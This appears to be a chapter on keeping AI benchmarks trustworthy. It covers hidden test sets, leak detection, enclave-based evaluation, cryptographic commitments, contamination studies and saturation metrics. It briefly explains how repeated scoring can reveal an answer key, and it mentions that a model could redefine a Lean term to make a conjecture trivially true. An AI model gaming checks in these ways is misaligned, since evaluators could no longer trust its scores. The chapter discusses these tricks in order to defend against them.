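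ARC Prize has two levels of hidden tasks, semi-private and private. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a technical report on that year's competition, says that ARC-AGI-2 includes 120 of each, along with 400 public training tasks.

Results on the private tasks determine the ranking in the yearly competition on Kaggle, a website for machine learning contests. Entrants submit a program, and Kaggle runs it on the hidden tasks without internet access, so neither the entrant nor any AI company receives the tasks. This also rules out GPT, Claude and Gemini, which entrants can reach only over the internet, so the best-protected set provides no scores for the models that most people use.

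ARC Prize created the semi-private set, which it announced in *Introducing the ARC-AGI Public Leaderboard*, to test models through companies' APIs. Nobody outside ARC Prize can download the tasks, and every company must agree not to keep the data. ARC Prize still accepts that some tasks may leak over time, so it calls the set only semi-private. It also turns off web search during tests, because a model's search query could carry part of a task onto the web.

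Keeping the same hidden tasks lets evaluators check whether a product matches its preview. A preview of OpenAI's o3 scored 76% on ARC-AGI-1's semi-private tasks at an estimated $200 per task, and 88% at an estimated $20,000 per task. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) reports that the version OpenAI later released scored 53% at medium effort. Both versions were tested on the same set, unlike in the dispute over o3's FrontierMath score, so the drop must have come from the model, its settings or chance.

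To detect leaks, ARC Prize watches the gap between scores on public and semi-private tasks. Developers can train on the public tasks, so models usually score higher on them. If the gap narrows, the semi-private tasks may have leaked. But the gap also narrows when models become good enough to solve nearly everything in both sets. In ARC-AGI-3 the public tasks are harder, so a leak of the semi-private tasks would widen the gap instead.

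ARC Prize also uses the gap to check the open-source programs it selects for its verified leaderboard. For ARC-AGI-2, it accepts a new score only if the public and semi-private results are within 3 points of each other. A score of 85% on 120 tasks has a standard error of 3.3 points, so an honest entry could easily fail this check by chance.

### Where ARC-AGI stands now

ARC-AGI-3, the current version, came out in March 2026. It consists of simple turn-based games without instructions, and a model has to discover the rules and the goal by playing. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public to find out how many actions people need, and it uses the results as a baseline for models.

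OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the semi-private games in ARC Prize's standard harness, where the model carries forward only the notes it saves. It scored 99.9% in another harness, which preserves its internal reasoning between moves, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reported that GPT-6.2 Astra has since reached 100% in the second harness. In the standard harness, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3%, behind Claude Fable 5.2, which leads with 81.2%. ARC Prize is working on ARC-AGI-4 and hopes to launch it in early 2027.

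Leaked tasks probably don't explain the near-perfect scores. If GPT-6 Astra had memorized the games, it should have done well in both harnesses, but it scored 37 points lower in the one where it had only its own notes. Results on the private set are further evidence that AI can solve unseen ARC tasks. In the 2026 competition, Yi-Chia Chen's program solved 91.25% of ARC-AGI-2's private tasks offline, compared with 24.03% for the previous year's winner.

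### Prompts and practice

When a company agrees not to keep data, outsiders can't inspect its servers to check that it has complied. Besides deliberate theft, there is a risk of accidental leaks. Engineers may store prompts to investigate faults, and another team may later add those records to a training set without knowing that they contain a test. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) argue in *Double Blind Evals* that both contracts and no-log systems could fail in this way. They don't cite a case in which a private benchmark leaked through an API, but such a leak would be hard for outsiders to detect.

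Evaluators don't have this problem when they test open-weight models, which they can download and run on their own computers. Developers of commercial models rarely hand over the weights, since these are expensive to produce and easy to copy.

Developers can train a model on a benchmark's format even if no hidden item leaks. ARC's files record each colour as a digit. According to *ARC Prize 2025 refinement loops drive AI reasoning progress* (2025), a summary of ARC Prize's own analysis, some models translated the digits into the right colours even when the prompt didn't explain them. Those models had evidently been trained on ARC material. This broke no rule, because ARC Prize publishes tasks for people to learn from, and it doesn't suggest that any hidden task had leaked. But a model that has learned the format has an advantage over an equally able model that hasn't, and hiding the items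 can't remove that advantage.

### What each score gives away

Scores also reveal information about hidden items. Suppose a test has 100 yes/no questions, and a server returns the exact number of correct answers. An entrant submits 100 guesses and scores 53, then changes only the first guess. If the score rises to 54, the new answer is right, and if it falls to 52, the old one was. By repeating this for the other questions, the entrant can work out the whole answer key in 100 submissions without understanding any of the questions. This method works much less well on a test like CritPt, because the server can only confirm a formula that the entrant has already guessed.

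Entrants can also use their scores to learn about the hidden questions. If a program skips every ARC task with a large grid, the drop in its score shows how many of those tasks it would have solved.

Honest entrants benefit from repeated scoring too. Suppose 100 programs each have a 50% chance of solving any given task on a 120-task test. The luckiest will typically score about 61%. A team that tries 100 such versions and keeps the highest scorer will therefore overestimate its progress by about 11 points.

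ARC Prize scores teams repeatedly in its competitions. Teams submitted 17,789 entries in ARC Prize (2024) and 15,154 in ARC Prize (2025). In 2026 they submitted 98,208 across two competitions, or about 12 per team, according to Faisal.

### The Ladder

Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt proposed a remedy in *The Ladder* (2015). Their mechanism publishes a new score only when it beats the best so far by a set margin:

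1. Choose a margin, such as 5 points.
2. Score each new entry on the hidden items, but keep the result secret.
3. If the score beats the published best by more than the margin, round it to the nearest multiple of the margin and publish it as the new best.
4. Otherwise, show the old best again.

The first entry has no earlier score to beat, so the mechanism simply rounds and publishes its score. Five entries on a test of 100 questions might go as follows:

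| Entry | Secret score | Score it has to beat | Published best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61 | None | 60 |
| 2 | 64 | 65 | 60 |
| 3 | 58 | 65 | 60 |
| 4 | 67 | 65 | 65 |
| 5 | 69 | 70 | 65 |

An entrant who starts from 61 and changes one answer at a time will see "60" after every attempt and learn almost nothing. With a 5-point margin, the published best score can rise at most 20 times, no matter how many entries arrive. The proof depends on this limit because it allows relatively few possible histories of published scores, which leaves entrants few ways to adapt to the hidden items.

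Blum and Hardt prove that the best published score is very likely to stay close to the best entry's true accuracy, meaning its accuracy on all questions of that kind, even if entrants design every entry in response to earlier scores. With a well-chosen margin, the largest likely error is proportional to the cube root of log(*kn*)/*n*, where *n* is the number of hidden items and *k* the number of entries. Halving the error takes about eight times as many items. On a test with 10,000 items, increasing the entries from a thousand to a million raises the error by only about 13%. If the server published exact scores instead, the worst-case error could grow with the square root of the number of entries.

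The Ladder's guarantee is too weak for most current AI benchmarks because they have too few items. With 120 items and 100,000 entries, the bound is wider than the whole scale from 0 to 100%, and a useful bound would require tens of thousands of items. The Ladder would still stop someone from working out the answers by changing one at a time, but it also hides small, real improvements. Because it publishes only the best score so far, it suits a competition better than a leaderboard that lists every model.

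ARC Prize limits the damage by using separate sets of tasks. According to ARC Prize, the 2025 competition used semi-private tasks for the standings while it was running and private tasks for the final ranking. Tuning a program to the semi-private tasks therefore did little to improve a team's final rank. Teams also had to publish their solutions before they learned their final scores.

Scores on a running leaderboard can differ noticeably from final ones. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, reports a best score of 75.56 on the running leaderboard for ARC-AGI-3, while Tufa Labs won that competition with a final score of 72.56%. Picking the luckiest entries would produce such a drop, although the final games may also have been harder.

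ARC Prize refuses to let companies use its testing repeatedly as a development tool for commercial models. This keeps the number of scores small, which probably protects 120 tasks better than any formula would.

### Testing inside an enclave

In August 2026 Google DeepMind and several partners announced a way to test a commercial model without showing its developer the prompts. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes the pilot as the first such test of a proprietary, "frontier class" model. The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which is small and fairly old.

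The method relies on a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer whose memory is encrypted by the processor. The processor creates a new key each time the enclave starts, and the key exists only inside the processor. If the machine's owner copies the enclave's memory, they get only scrambled data.

Even with encryption, the software inside the enclave could send the prompts to someone. Attestation lets users check what software is running. As each layer of software loads, the machine computes its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the software. The chip then signs the list of fingerprints with a secret key, and the manufacturer's certificate confirms that the signature comes from a genuine chip. Users compare the fingerprints with those of the software they expect. If the source code is public and always produces an identical program, they can build it themselves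 and compute the right fingerprint. They also send a random number, which the chip has to include in the signed report, to make sure that the report is new.

Trask and colleagues set out a procedure for two parties who want to keep secrets from each other:

1. The developer prepares the model's weights and the code that runs it, and the evaluator prepares the prompts and any code for analysing the results.
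2. One party rents a machine and starts the enclave. This party can switch the enclave off but has no other special control over it.
3. Each party asks for an attestation report and checks the fingerprints.
4. If their programs need to fit together, the parties exchange dummy versions of the model and the test to develop against.
5. Each party sends its code and secret files to the enclave.
6. Each party reviews the other's code. A party may black out sensitive passages if a program confirms that they use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out.
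7. Once both approve, the enclave runs the model on the prompts and releases the results to whichever party they have agreed on.

PySyft, a program from the nonprofit OpenMined, manages these steps. In 2024 OpenMined had rehearsed an earlier version with Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute. They ran GPT-2, an old model that anyone can download, on five rows of a public biology dataset, so neither side risked exposing secrets. The rehearsal showed which security features were still missing.

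In the 2026 pilot, AVERI, a nonprofit that works on auditing AI, tested the proprietary model on prompts from the reserve of MLCommons' AILuminate benchmark. No model had ever processed these prompts, which cover weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a separate test with its own prompts about content that would be harmful in Singapore. Both tests used a machine in Google's cloud with an Intel processor and an NVIDIA H100 graphics chip. Google could not see the prompts or the responses, and the evaluators could not see the weights, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*. AVERI decrypted the responses to its prompts, and its staff graded them.

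The joint report gives no scores for the model, so it tells readers that the procedure worked but nothing about how safe Gemini is.

### What each side still had to trust

An enclave protects its users as long as the cloud provider and the chip maker don't collude. In the pilot, the cloud provider was Google, which also owned the model, so the evaluators were relying on Intel and NVIDIA to protect their prompts from the company they were testing.

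They also had to trust Google directly in several ways. Gemini runs on proprietary code, and rewriting it with open-source parts would have taken too much work, so AVERI could not inspect all of it. The source code for the enclave's operating system is open, but nobody outside Google could build an identical copy to check its fingerprint. Google's own service signed and verified the attestation report. Trask and colleagues disclose all this, and AVERI knew about the unchecked code and accepted it. Half of their report's 30 authors work at Google.

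Attestation covers the software but not which weights Google loaded into it. The evaluators had to take Google's word that these were the weights behind the commercial product. An evaluator could check this roughly by sending harmless questions to both the enclave and the public service and comparing the answers.

Google took a smaller risk. It had to trust that the hardware and the evaluators' code would not reveal the weights. It also could not dispute the grades, because it could not read the responses.

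Despite these gaps, the pilot protected the prompts better than an API would have. To steal them, Google would have had to hide something in its code or subvert the enclave, whereas with an API it only has to keep a log. The pilot also removed the ordinary logs through which prompts might reach a training set by accident.

The name "double-blind" is misleading, however. In a double-blind medical trial, neither the patients nor the researchers who assess them know who received the real treatment, so their expectations can't influence the results. AVERI's staff knew they were grading a Google model, and the enclave would not have prevented them from grading it harshly if they had expected it to do badly. "Mutually secret" would describe the method better. An evaluator could also blind the grading by mixing in responses from other models and removing the models' names.

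The method is also not yet ready for routine use. Trask and colleagues put the computing overhead below 5%, and they found that legal agreements and code review took more effort than the hardware. But they have not yet extended the method to the largest models, which need many connected machines, whereas Flash-Lite fits on one. If they succeed, ARC Prize could test commercial models on tasks that no company has received. Developers could still practise the format, and published scores would reveal a little about the tasks.

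### What secrecy costs

Hidden items get fewer outside checks, as the errors in FrontierMath and the dispute over CritPt's answers showed. Users also have to trust the owner to follow its own rules. ARC Prize says that no test on semi-private tasks may cost more than $10,000, but it lists twelve such runs for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 that each cost at least $17,332. ARC Prize may have a good reason for the exception. Readers can spot the exception only because ARC Prize publishes its costs, and they have no similar way to check who has seen the private tasks.

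The owner also decides which models to test. For its verified leaderboard, ARC Prize requires commercial APIs to bring in more than $10 million a month, reasoning that companies with many customers have less reason to build a model that is good only at ARC. A start-up with an excellent model may therefore have to wait. ARC Prize says it doesn't test everyone because its staff is small, testing costs money and it needs to limit exposure of the hidden tasks. Each additional test makes the set slightly less secret, so an owner who wants to keep using it has to refuse some requests.

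Hidden tests are slower for researchers to use and less informative. Someone developing a new training method may want to run a test every hour and look at the wrong answers, as researchers could with CIFAR-10. With a hidden test, they may have to wait for the owner and then get only one number, with no explanation of what went wrong. Automatic scoring solves part of the problem, as shown by the 98,208 entries in 2026, but those entrants had to fit their programs into Kaggle's limits on time and hardware. Frieder, for example, had to compress a 176-billion-parameter model to run it there.

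### Samples and auditors

An owner can publish a few items so that readers can judge their style and quality. But the sample may mislead readers, because the owner chooses it and it may be easier or harder than the rest. The public tasks are easier than the semi-private ones in ARC-AGI-1 but harder in ARC-AGI-3.

Outside auditors can examine the hidden items under a confidentiality agreement. A panel of three professors reviews ARC Prize's methods and security, but not every result. An auditor would not need to see many items to detect a high error rate. About 42% of the problems in FrontierMath's first version needed correction or removal, so the chance that ten randomly chosen problems were all sound was about 0.4%.

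This calculation assumes that the auditor recognizes errors, but the reviewers who checked Epoch AI's random sample in 2024 evidently missed most of them. For research-level questions, an auditor would probably learn more by spending a few days on each of ten items than an hour on each of a hundred.

### Cryptographic commitments

Auditors and readers also need to know that the owner hasn't changed the test after seeing the results. An owner who disliked a model's score could quietly replace items or change the answer key. A cryptographic commitment fixes the items in advance without revealing them. Before testing begins, the owner computes a hash of each question and its answer and publishes the hashes. Nobody can recover a long, unknown text from a good hash. When the owner later reveals an item, anyone can recompute its hash and check it against the published one.

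When the questions are public and the owner publishes a hash of each answer, short answers need extra protection. An AIME answer is one of 1,000 whole numbers, so a computer could hash all of them in an instant and find the one that matches. To prevent this, the owner adds a long random string to each answer before hashing it and keeps the string secret until revealing the answers.

An owner can also commit to a whole test with a single hash. The owner hashes each item with its random string, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one hash is left. To prove later that an item belongs to a set of 1,024, the owner reveals that item, its random string and ten hashes, while the other 1,023 items stay secret.

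This works well with an audit. The auditor chooses random positions in the list, the owner shows the auditor those items in private, and the auditor checks them against the published hash, so the owner can't substitute better items. If the test runs inside an enclave, the software could check the prompts the same way before running the model.

A commitment doesn't show that the answers are right, that nobody has leaked them or that the owner marked the responses fairly. It would have locked in FrontierMath's wrong answers along with the correct ones. An owner who finds errors therefore has to publish a new commitment and keep the old one on record. Once the test is retired and its items are public, outsiders can compare the two versions and see what the owner changed.

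## Testing with new items each time

Evaluators can avoid many of the problems of public and hidden tests by using items that did not exist, or had no known answer, when developers collected their models' training data. An API log that records the items can ruin a private test that its owner wants to reuse, but it does little harm if nobody will use the items again. After the test, the evaluator can publish everything and let outsiders check it. But someone has to keep finding new items.

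### Contests and other dated items

LiveCodeBench, released in 2024, collects programming problems from contest websites such as LeetCode and AtCoder, records the date of each, and runs models' programs against test cases. Testers can count only problems published after a model's training data ends, or compare its scores on problems from before and after that date. One DeepSeek coding model, released around September 2023, did much worse on LeetCode problems from that month onwards than on earlier ones. LiveBench applies the same idea to several subjects, including mathematics and data analysis, and regularly replaces some of its questions.

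A drop in scores after the cutoff doesn't prove contamination, because the later problems may be harder. *MathArena* (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) used human contestants' results to account for differences in difficulty. The project tests models on mathematics contests within hours or days of each event. By the time of the paper, it had covered more than 50 models and 162 problems from seven competitions.

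The team compared models' scores on the 2024 and 2025 AIME, assuming that contestants were about equally able in both years. Suppose a model scores 50% on the 2025 exam, ahead of 90% of contestants, and that a contestant needed 55% to do as well in 2024. The model's expected 2024 score is then 55%. If it scores 70%, a difference in difficulty between the exams doesn't explain the extra 15 points.

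Many models scored 10 to 20 points higher on AIME 2024 than expected, and one, QwQ-Preview-32B, scored about 40 points higher. The gaps were much smaller on HMMT, a less prominent contest run by Harvard and MIT students. The AIME has only 30 problems, so 10 points is three problems, and the 2024 problems may have suited AI models in a way that didn't affect students. But luck can't plausibly explain a 40-point gap, and the contrast with HMMT makes contamination the most likely cause of the general pattern.

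New exams can also contain old problems. Balunovic and colleagues found similar versions online of 8 of the 30 AIME 2025 problems and 1 of the 30 HMMT problems. Most of these were among the easier problems, and the team concluded that the overlap did not affect the overall results.

MathArena marks final answers with a program and has a language model check the marking. When the two disagree, a person looks at the answer. Each model answers every problem four times, and MathArena calculates its published margins of error as if those answers were independent. For GPT-5's average of 91.3% on four contests, the margin is ±2.4 points. If the model solved the same problems on all four attempts, the margin would be about ±4.9 points.

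That high average reveals another weakness, since there are few harder contests with short answers. GPT-5 already scored 95% on AIME 2025, where the top 1% of human contestants scored 84.4%. Contests that require proofs are harder, but people have to grade them. MathArena has since added items from new research papers, according to *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026). ArXivMath requires final answers, ArXivLean requires proofs that a computer can check, and BrokenArXiv uses plausible but false statements to test models' reliability.

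New papers appear every day, so this supply won't run out soon. But the answer is usually public before the test begins, which leaves the evaluator little time and makes it risky to allow web searches.

Dates are useful outside mathematics too. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test of hacking ability that uses software vulnerabilities from June to August 2026. OpenAI built it out of concern that exposure to older vulnerabilities had affected scores on existing tests.

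### Items from a program

A computer program can produce new items much faster than any contest. For example, a programmer can replace the numbers in the GSM8K problem about James's letters with variables, so that James writes *p* pages to each of *f* friends *t* times a week. He then writes 52*pft* pages a year. If *p* and *f* range from 2 to 9 and *t* from 1 to 7, this template yields 8 × 8 × 7 = 448 problems, and the program computes every answer.

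These 448 problems provide much less information than 448 unrelated ones, because a model that has worked out the formula will probably solve them all. GSM-Symbolic, a 2024 benchmark from researchers at Apple, has 100 templates based on GSM8K, with 50 versions of each. If results within a template have a correlation of 0.2, the 5,000 problems provide only about as much information as 460 unrelated ones. A single mistake in a template can also affect every answer. If a programmer writes 50 weeks instead of 52, all 448 reference answers are wrong.

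A developer who has the program that generates test items, or can imitate it from published examples, can train a model on thousands of similar problems. A search for copied items would find nothing, even though the model had learned the formula behind them. Balunovic and colleagues object to altered versions of existing problems because the reasoning needed to solve them stays the same. Evaluators can keep some templates secret, but people must still write new ones when the old ones become familiar.

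For some abilities, generated items remain a valid test even if the model has trained on the generator's output. A model that can multiply any two ten-digit numbers has learned to multiply, however much it practised. Generated items therefore suit narrow skills whose full range a program can sample, but they are much weaker evidence about mathematical reasoning in general.

### First Proof

First Proof, a project run by mathematicians at several American universities, collects problems that researchers have solved in their own work but not published. TheoPhysEval also asked experts for new problems, but First Proof uses each set only once and grades complete proofs.

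In February 2026, *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues) published ten questions with encrypted answers. Anyone could try them for a week, but nobody formally graded the results or checked whether people had helped the AI systems. OpenAI's *First Proof submissions* acknowledged that, for some problems, people had chosen the best of a few attempts.

*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes the second test, which the organizers ran themselves. Contributors first tried their problems on several models, through a service that kept no data, and dropped two problems that were too close to existing results. An expert also checked each human proof. Four AI systems then attempted the final ten problems, seven of which received at least one passing solution.

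A new problem can still be solved largely with existing work. Richard Schwartz had published a proof that a smooth paper Möbius band must be more than √3 times as long as it is wide. For First Proof, he posed a version in which the surface consists of flat triangles. Three systems solved it, all by adapting his proof. Several solutions reused his terms and labels without citing him. Adapting a proof is real mathematical work, but it is easier than inventing one. Schwartz had worked on the original problem on and off for about four years.

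The third test, in October 2026, used ten problems with human proofs of at most 12 pages. Each of five systems had 24 hours and no human help. Thirty reviewers then graded the solutions without knowing which system had written them. First Proof (2026) announced the results, and *From Solvers to Research* (2026) lists all five scores:

| System | AI models it used | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
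| ProofCouncil | GPT-6 Astra and several others | 9 of 10 |
| GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Astra | 7 of 10 |
| MerLean | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol | 4 of 10 |
| Siege | Claude Opus 5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Humanize | Kimi K3 (open-weight) | 0 of 10 |

GPT-6 Astra's run cost $36, or about $5 per solved problem. ProofCouncil, a harness from an academic team, solved two more problems but cost $1,888, which is over $900 for each extra solution. Humanize cost about $2,000, and every solution it submitted contained major errors. This is clear evidence against Humanize, but thin evidence about open-weight models as a group, because Humanize is one harness running one such model. MerLean used GPT-6 Astra but solved fewer problems than the model did alone.

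For the first time, wrong answers could lose marks. Reviewers scored correctness from −1 to 1, a missing answer counted as 0, and a solution needed an average of at least 0.5 to pass. If a correct proof earns 1 and a wrong one −1, a system with a probability *p* of being right has an expected score of 2*p* − 1, so it should submit only when *p* is above one half. Siege, Anthropic's entry, withheld five answers, according to *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026). The count of solved problems does not reflect this restraint, so by that measure Siege did no better than a system that got three right and submitted seven bad proofs, although the bad proofs would have wasted the reviewers' time.

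Ten problems are too few to compare systems with similar scores reliably. A score of seven has a standard error of about 1.4 problems, so ProofCouncil's lead over GPT-6 Astra could be due to chance.

On 14 October, First Proof published the problems, solutions, reviews and records of the AI runs. Outsiders can now check all of it, which they can't do with hidden tests, but new systems can't easily earn comparable scores. *Continual Graph Memory* reports that when the team behind a harness called Ansatz later tried the same problems, a language model compared the results with the published answers but did not review the proofs. This kind of grading can give credit to a proof that reaches the right conclusion by a faulty argument.

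### Open problems and Tao's complaints

A model can't have memorized the answer to a problem that nobody has solved. By 2026 AI had solved many such problems, but outsiders could learn little from the announcements about how often it succeeded. Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the age of AI*, complained that developers announced successes but not failures. They also often left out the number of attempts, the amount of computing and human help, and how much of the solution was already in the literature. Adamczewski and Bloom add that nobody systematically tried different models on the same problems.

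In August 2026, for example, OpenAI announced ten new results and put the cost of each at under $2,000, but Willison (2026) pointed out that the company did not report how many problems the model had failed to solve at that cost. An earlier case shows how a solution already in the literature can be mistaken for a new one. In October 2025 an OpenAI vice president claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős (SiliconANGLE, 2026). GPT-5 had in fact found existing solutions that Thomas Bloom, who runs a website about Erdős's problems, had not known about.

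FrontierMath Erdős, which Epoch AI launched in September 2026, tests models on a fixed list of these problems. Bloom chose 68 of the 652 then open on his website, looking for problems whose solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal if a person had found it. He admits that the choice is a matter of taste, and it favours his own areas of mathematics.

Each model gets one attempt per problem, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. It has no internet access, but it can search an offline collection of 476,000 mathematics papers dated up to 2022. Using a fixed list of problems makes it possible to calculate a success rate, the budget limits the cost, and the models work without human help. This setup addresses all of these complaints except the one about the literature, which Adamczewski and Bloom dealt with by choosing open problems. Even so, a solution to an open problem may only recombine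 known ideas, and experts need time to judge how original it is.

Since there is no answer key, a model has to write its proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each step. It may prove or disprove the conjecture. A checking program then confirms that the proof is valid and that the model has not altered the statement. Without the second check, a model could redefine a term to make the conjecture trivially true.

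Epoch AI's earlier set, FrontierMath: Open Problems, requires solvers to produce objects, such as graphs, that a custom program can check. Epoch AI removed two of the problems in July 2026 because their checkers could not reliably recognize a correct solution. It also estimates that 10–40% of the problems have no solution of the required kind. Lean avoids both difficulties if the problem is translated into it correctly. Bloom reviewed the 18 statements that AI had translated for the benchmark.

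Writing proofs in Lean adds a lot of work. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes an 18-page AI proof about distances between points. The Lean version took 1.2 million lines of code, mainly because it had to include a proof of a known theorem missing from Lean's library. A low score on the benchmark may therefore understate a model's mathematical ability.

### Results on the Erdős problems

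A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68 problems, or 3%. The other four models (Claude Fable 5, Claude Fable 5.1, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol) solved none. A model with a 3% chance of solving each problem would score zero about one time in eight, so the scores alone are weak evidence that Astra is better. Astra's repeated attempts are more convincing, because it solved one of its two problems in all six attempts and the other in all four.

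Epoch AI also made attempts with larger budgets and different settings. Counting these, Astra solved five problems, at a total cost of more than $220,000. One of them, from 1931, concerns sets of whole numbers in which every subset has a different sum, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8. Erdős conjectured that in a set of *n* such numbers, the largest must be at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. Astra disproved this by showing that no fixed fraction works.

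Astra's first disproof came during the benchmark run but did not count towards the 3%. OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, so Epoch AI measured its spending at the prices of GPT-5.6 Sol, which were about half as high. The solution turned out to have cost $405. A slightly larger budget would therefore have raised Astra's score from two problems to three.

Epoch AI reports that people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October. Many of the solutions came from OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, a 6 October release of results from an unreleased model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) says the release had results for 372 of about 4,000 problems attempted. OpenAI described 63% of the 372 as fully solved, which is about 6% of all the problems attempted.

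This release addressed some of Tao's complaints, because OpenAI disclosed the number of problems attempted and the average compute used per result (about three hours of ChatGPT Pro). But OpenAI published the prompts for only ten results. The count of 17 solved problems can't serve as a benchmark score because the solutions come from several systems and from efforts outside the benchmark's budget.

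### The cost of renewal

New items can also be easier or harder than the old ones, which makes scores difficult to compare. Suppose a model scores 60% on a spring test and its successor scores 70% on an autumn one. If the old model would have scored 68% on the autumn test, only 2 of the 10 points reflect progress. MathArena could use students' results to correct for this, but the same correction would be hard for First Proof because its ten problems come from different branches of research and few people could attempt them all.

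OpenAI's entry solved five problems in First Proof's second test and seven in the third. The difference of two is smaller than its standard error, which is about 2.1. The tests also had different limits on the length of human proofs, 8 pages in the second and 12 in the third. *From Solvers to Research* advises against pooling the results because the scoring changed and the problems were new.

The simplest remedy is to run the old models again on each new test. OpenAI's entry in the second test cost only $117 to run, but ten more proofs would need 20 to 30 extra reviews, at two or three reviewers per proof. Some old models are also no longer available. MathArena stops testing a model once its developer releases a strictly better one, which saves money but leaves fewer models with scores on both old and new contests. Statistical methods can use these shared models to link different tests, if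 enough of them remain.

First Proof also needs new problems and about 30 reviewers for every round, and plans the next for January 2027. Contributors have to find results that are unpublished, have short proofs and are still hard for AI. This is getting more difficult, since at least one system solved each problem in the third test. Contributors must also keep their problems away from ordinary AI services, which will increasingly inconvenience mathematicians who use AI in their research.

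Open problems run out as their solutions become public, because later models may learn those solutions. Adamczewski and Bloom therefore plan to leave out problems solved before a model's training cutoff and compare all models on the rest. If a future model trains on all 17 solutions, only 51 problems will remain for the comparison. The two problems that Astra solved to score 3% will be among those removed, so Astra will score zero on the remaining set, the same as the four models it beat.

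## When a benchmark stops telling models apart

Evaluators can't use a test to rank models that all score zero or all score close to 100%. Scores on popular benchmarks tend to start near the bottom and finish near the top. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) measured how far scores on 60 language-model benchmarks had moved toward the top and looked for features that keep some benchmarks useful for longer.

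### Saturation and stagnation

Akhtar and colleagues call a benchmark saturated if the best models' scores are too close to separate statistically and are near the highest score achievable in practice. If the scores are bunched well below that maximum, the benchmark has stagnated. A stagnant benchmark can become useful again when a new kind of model arrives, such as one that reasons at length or uses tools.

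The definition doesn't depend on human performance, because models that all match people on a test can still differ clearly from one another, and many benchmarks have no reliable human score.

The highest achievable score on a benchmark is often below 100%, and nobody knows exactly what it is. Errors in the answer key can therefore make a nearly saturated benchmark look difficult. Faulty tasks lowered the ceiling for SWE-bench Verified, so there was much less room to improve on the best score than there seemed to be. Flawed questions had the same effect on CMT-Benchmark, a test of condensed-matter physics. When Ansari and colleagues repaired or removed them, GPT-5.6-Sol's average score rose from 61.0% to 87.2%.

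### The saturation index

Akhtar and colleagues measure saturation by comparing the scores of the first- and fifth-ranked models, *s*₁ and *s*₅. They estimate the standard error of the gap between the two scores as √((*s*₁(1 − *s*₁) + *s*₅(1 − *s*₅))/*N*), where *N* is normally the number of items. *R* is the gap divided by this standard error, and the saturation index is *S* = exp(−*R*²). *S* is 1 if the two models tie and falls towards 0 as the gap widens. They call saturation high when *S* is at least 0.7 and very high when it is at least 0.9.

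However, the team sets *N* to √*n* instead of *n*, so a test with 400 items counts as if it had 20. Their benchmarks range from a few dozen items to several hundred thousand, and the ordinary formula would give the largest ones such tiny standard errors that they would hardly ever look saturated.

The choice of *N* can change the result. Suppose the first model scores 92% and the fifth 90% on 400 items. With *N* = 20, the standard error of the gap is 9.0 points, *R* is 0.22 and *S* is 0.95, which is very high. With *N* = 400, the standard error is 2.0 points, *R* is 0.99 and *S* is 0.38, which is moderate.

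The same happens with real benchmarks. The study works through five cases, and the last column below recalculates them with the full number of items:

| Benchmark | Items | Gap between first and fifth | *S* with √*n* | *S* with *n* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench | 1,000 | 1.1 points | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 1.0 points | 0.92 | 0.14 |
| LiveCodeBench | 1,000 | 3.9 points | 0.77 | under 0.01 |
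| TruthfulQA | 817 | 6.7 points | 0.55 | under 0.01 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 11.4 points | 0.22 | under 0.01 |

The five stay in the same order, but each moves into a less saturated category. When Akhtar and colleagues made this change for all 60 benchmarks, the old and new rankings had a correlation of 0.92, but only 18.3% of the benchmarks stayed in the same category. The index therefore ranks benchmarks reasonably well, but it is a poor way to decide whether any one of them is saturated.

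Neither version is clearly right. Using the full number of items makes the index too strict, because luck alone spreads scores out. If five equally able models made independent errors, the typical gap between first and fifth would be about 1.6 standard errors, and *S* would be about 0.07. But using the square root makes the index too lenient for large tests. With 10,000 items and scores around 90%, a gap of 2.5 points is about six ordinary standard errors, yet the index is still about 0.7. Some extra allowance is reasonable, since differences in prompts and harnesses don't shrink as a test gets longer, but there is no particular reason for using a square root.

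### What the 60 benchmarks had in common

The team chose most of the benchmarks because they appeared in at least five of 61 model reports that large developers published between January 2022 and November 2025. It added some widely cited tests and others that filled gaps, such as multilingual tests, and left out tests with images. The sample therefore represents popular text benchmarks, which have had more attention from developers than most.

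Saturation was high or very high in 29 of the 60, including 14 where it was very high. Using the full number of items instead of its square root would lower every *S*, so the count of 29 could fall but not rise.

Age and size were the most consistent predictors in a statistical model that included all the features. The effect of age looks small on its own, since the average index was 0.51 for benchmarks up to two years old and 0.60 for those over five, and the trend was not statistically significant. Citation counts made no clear difference once the team accounted for age.

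The effect of size is partly built into the formula, so the study was almost certain to find it. If a test grows from 100 items to 10,000 and the scores stay the same, an index of 0.95 falls to 0.60. The advice to write more items is still sound, because larger tests can detect smaller differences.

Multiple-choice tests were no more saturated than tests with free-form answers. Multilingual tests seemed less saturated than English ones, but they were 16 months newer on average. Tests written by experts were less saturated than others of similar age, and the team gave ARC-AGI as an example of one that had lasted. Models have since achieved near-perfect scores on ARC-AGI-3, so that example is already out of date.

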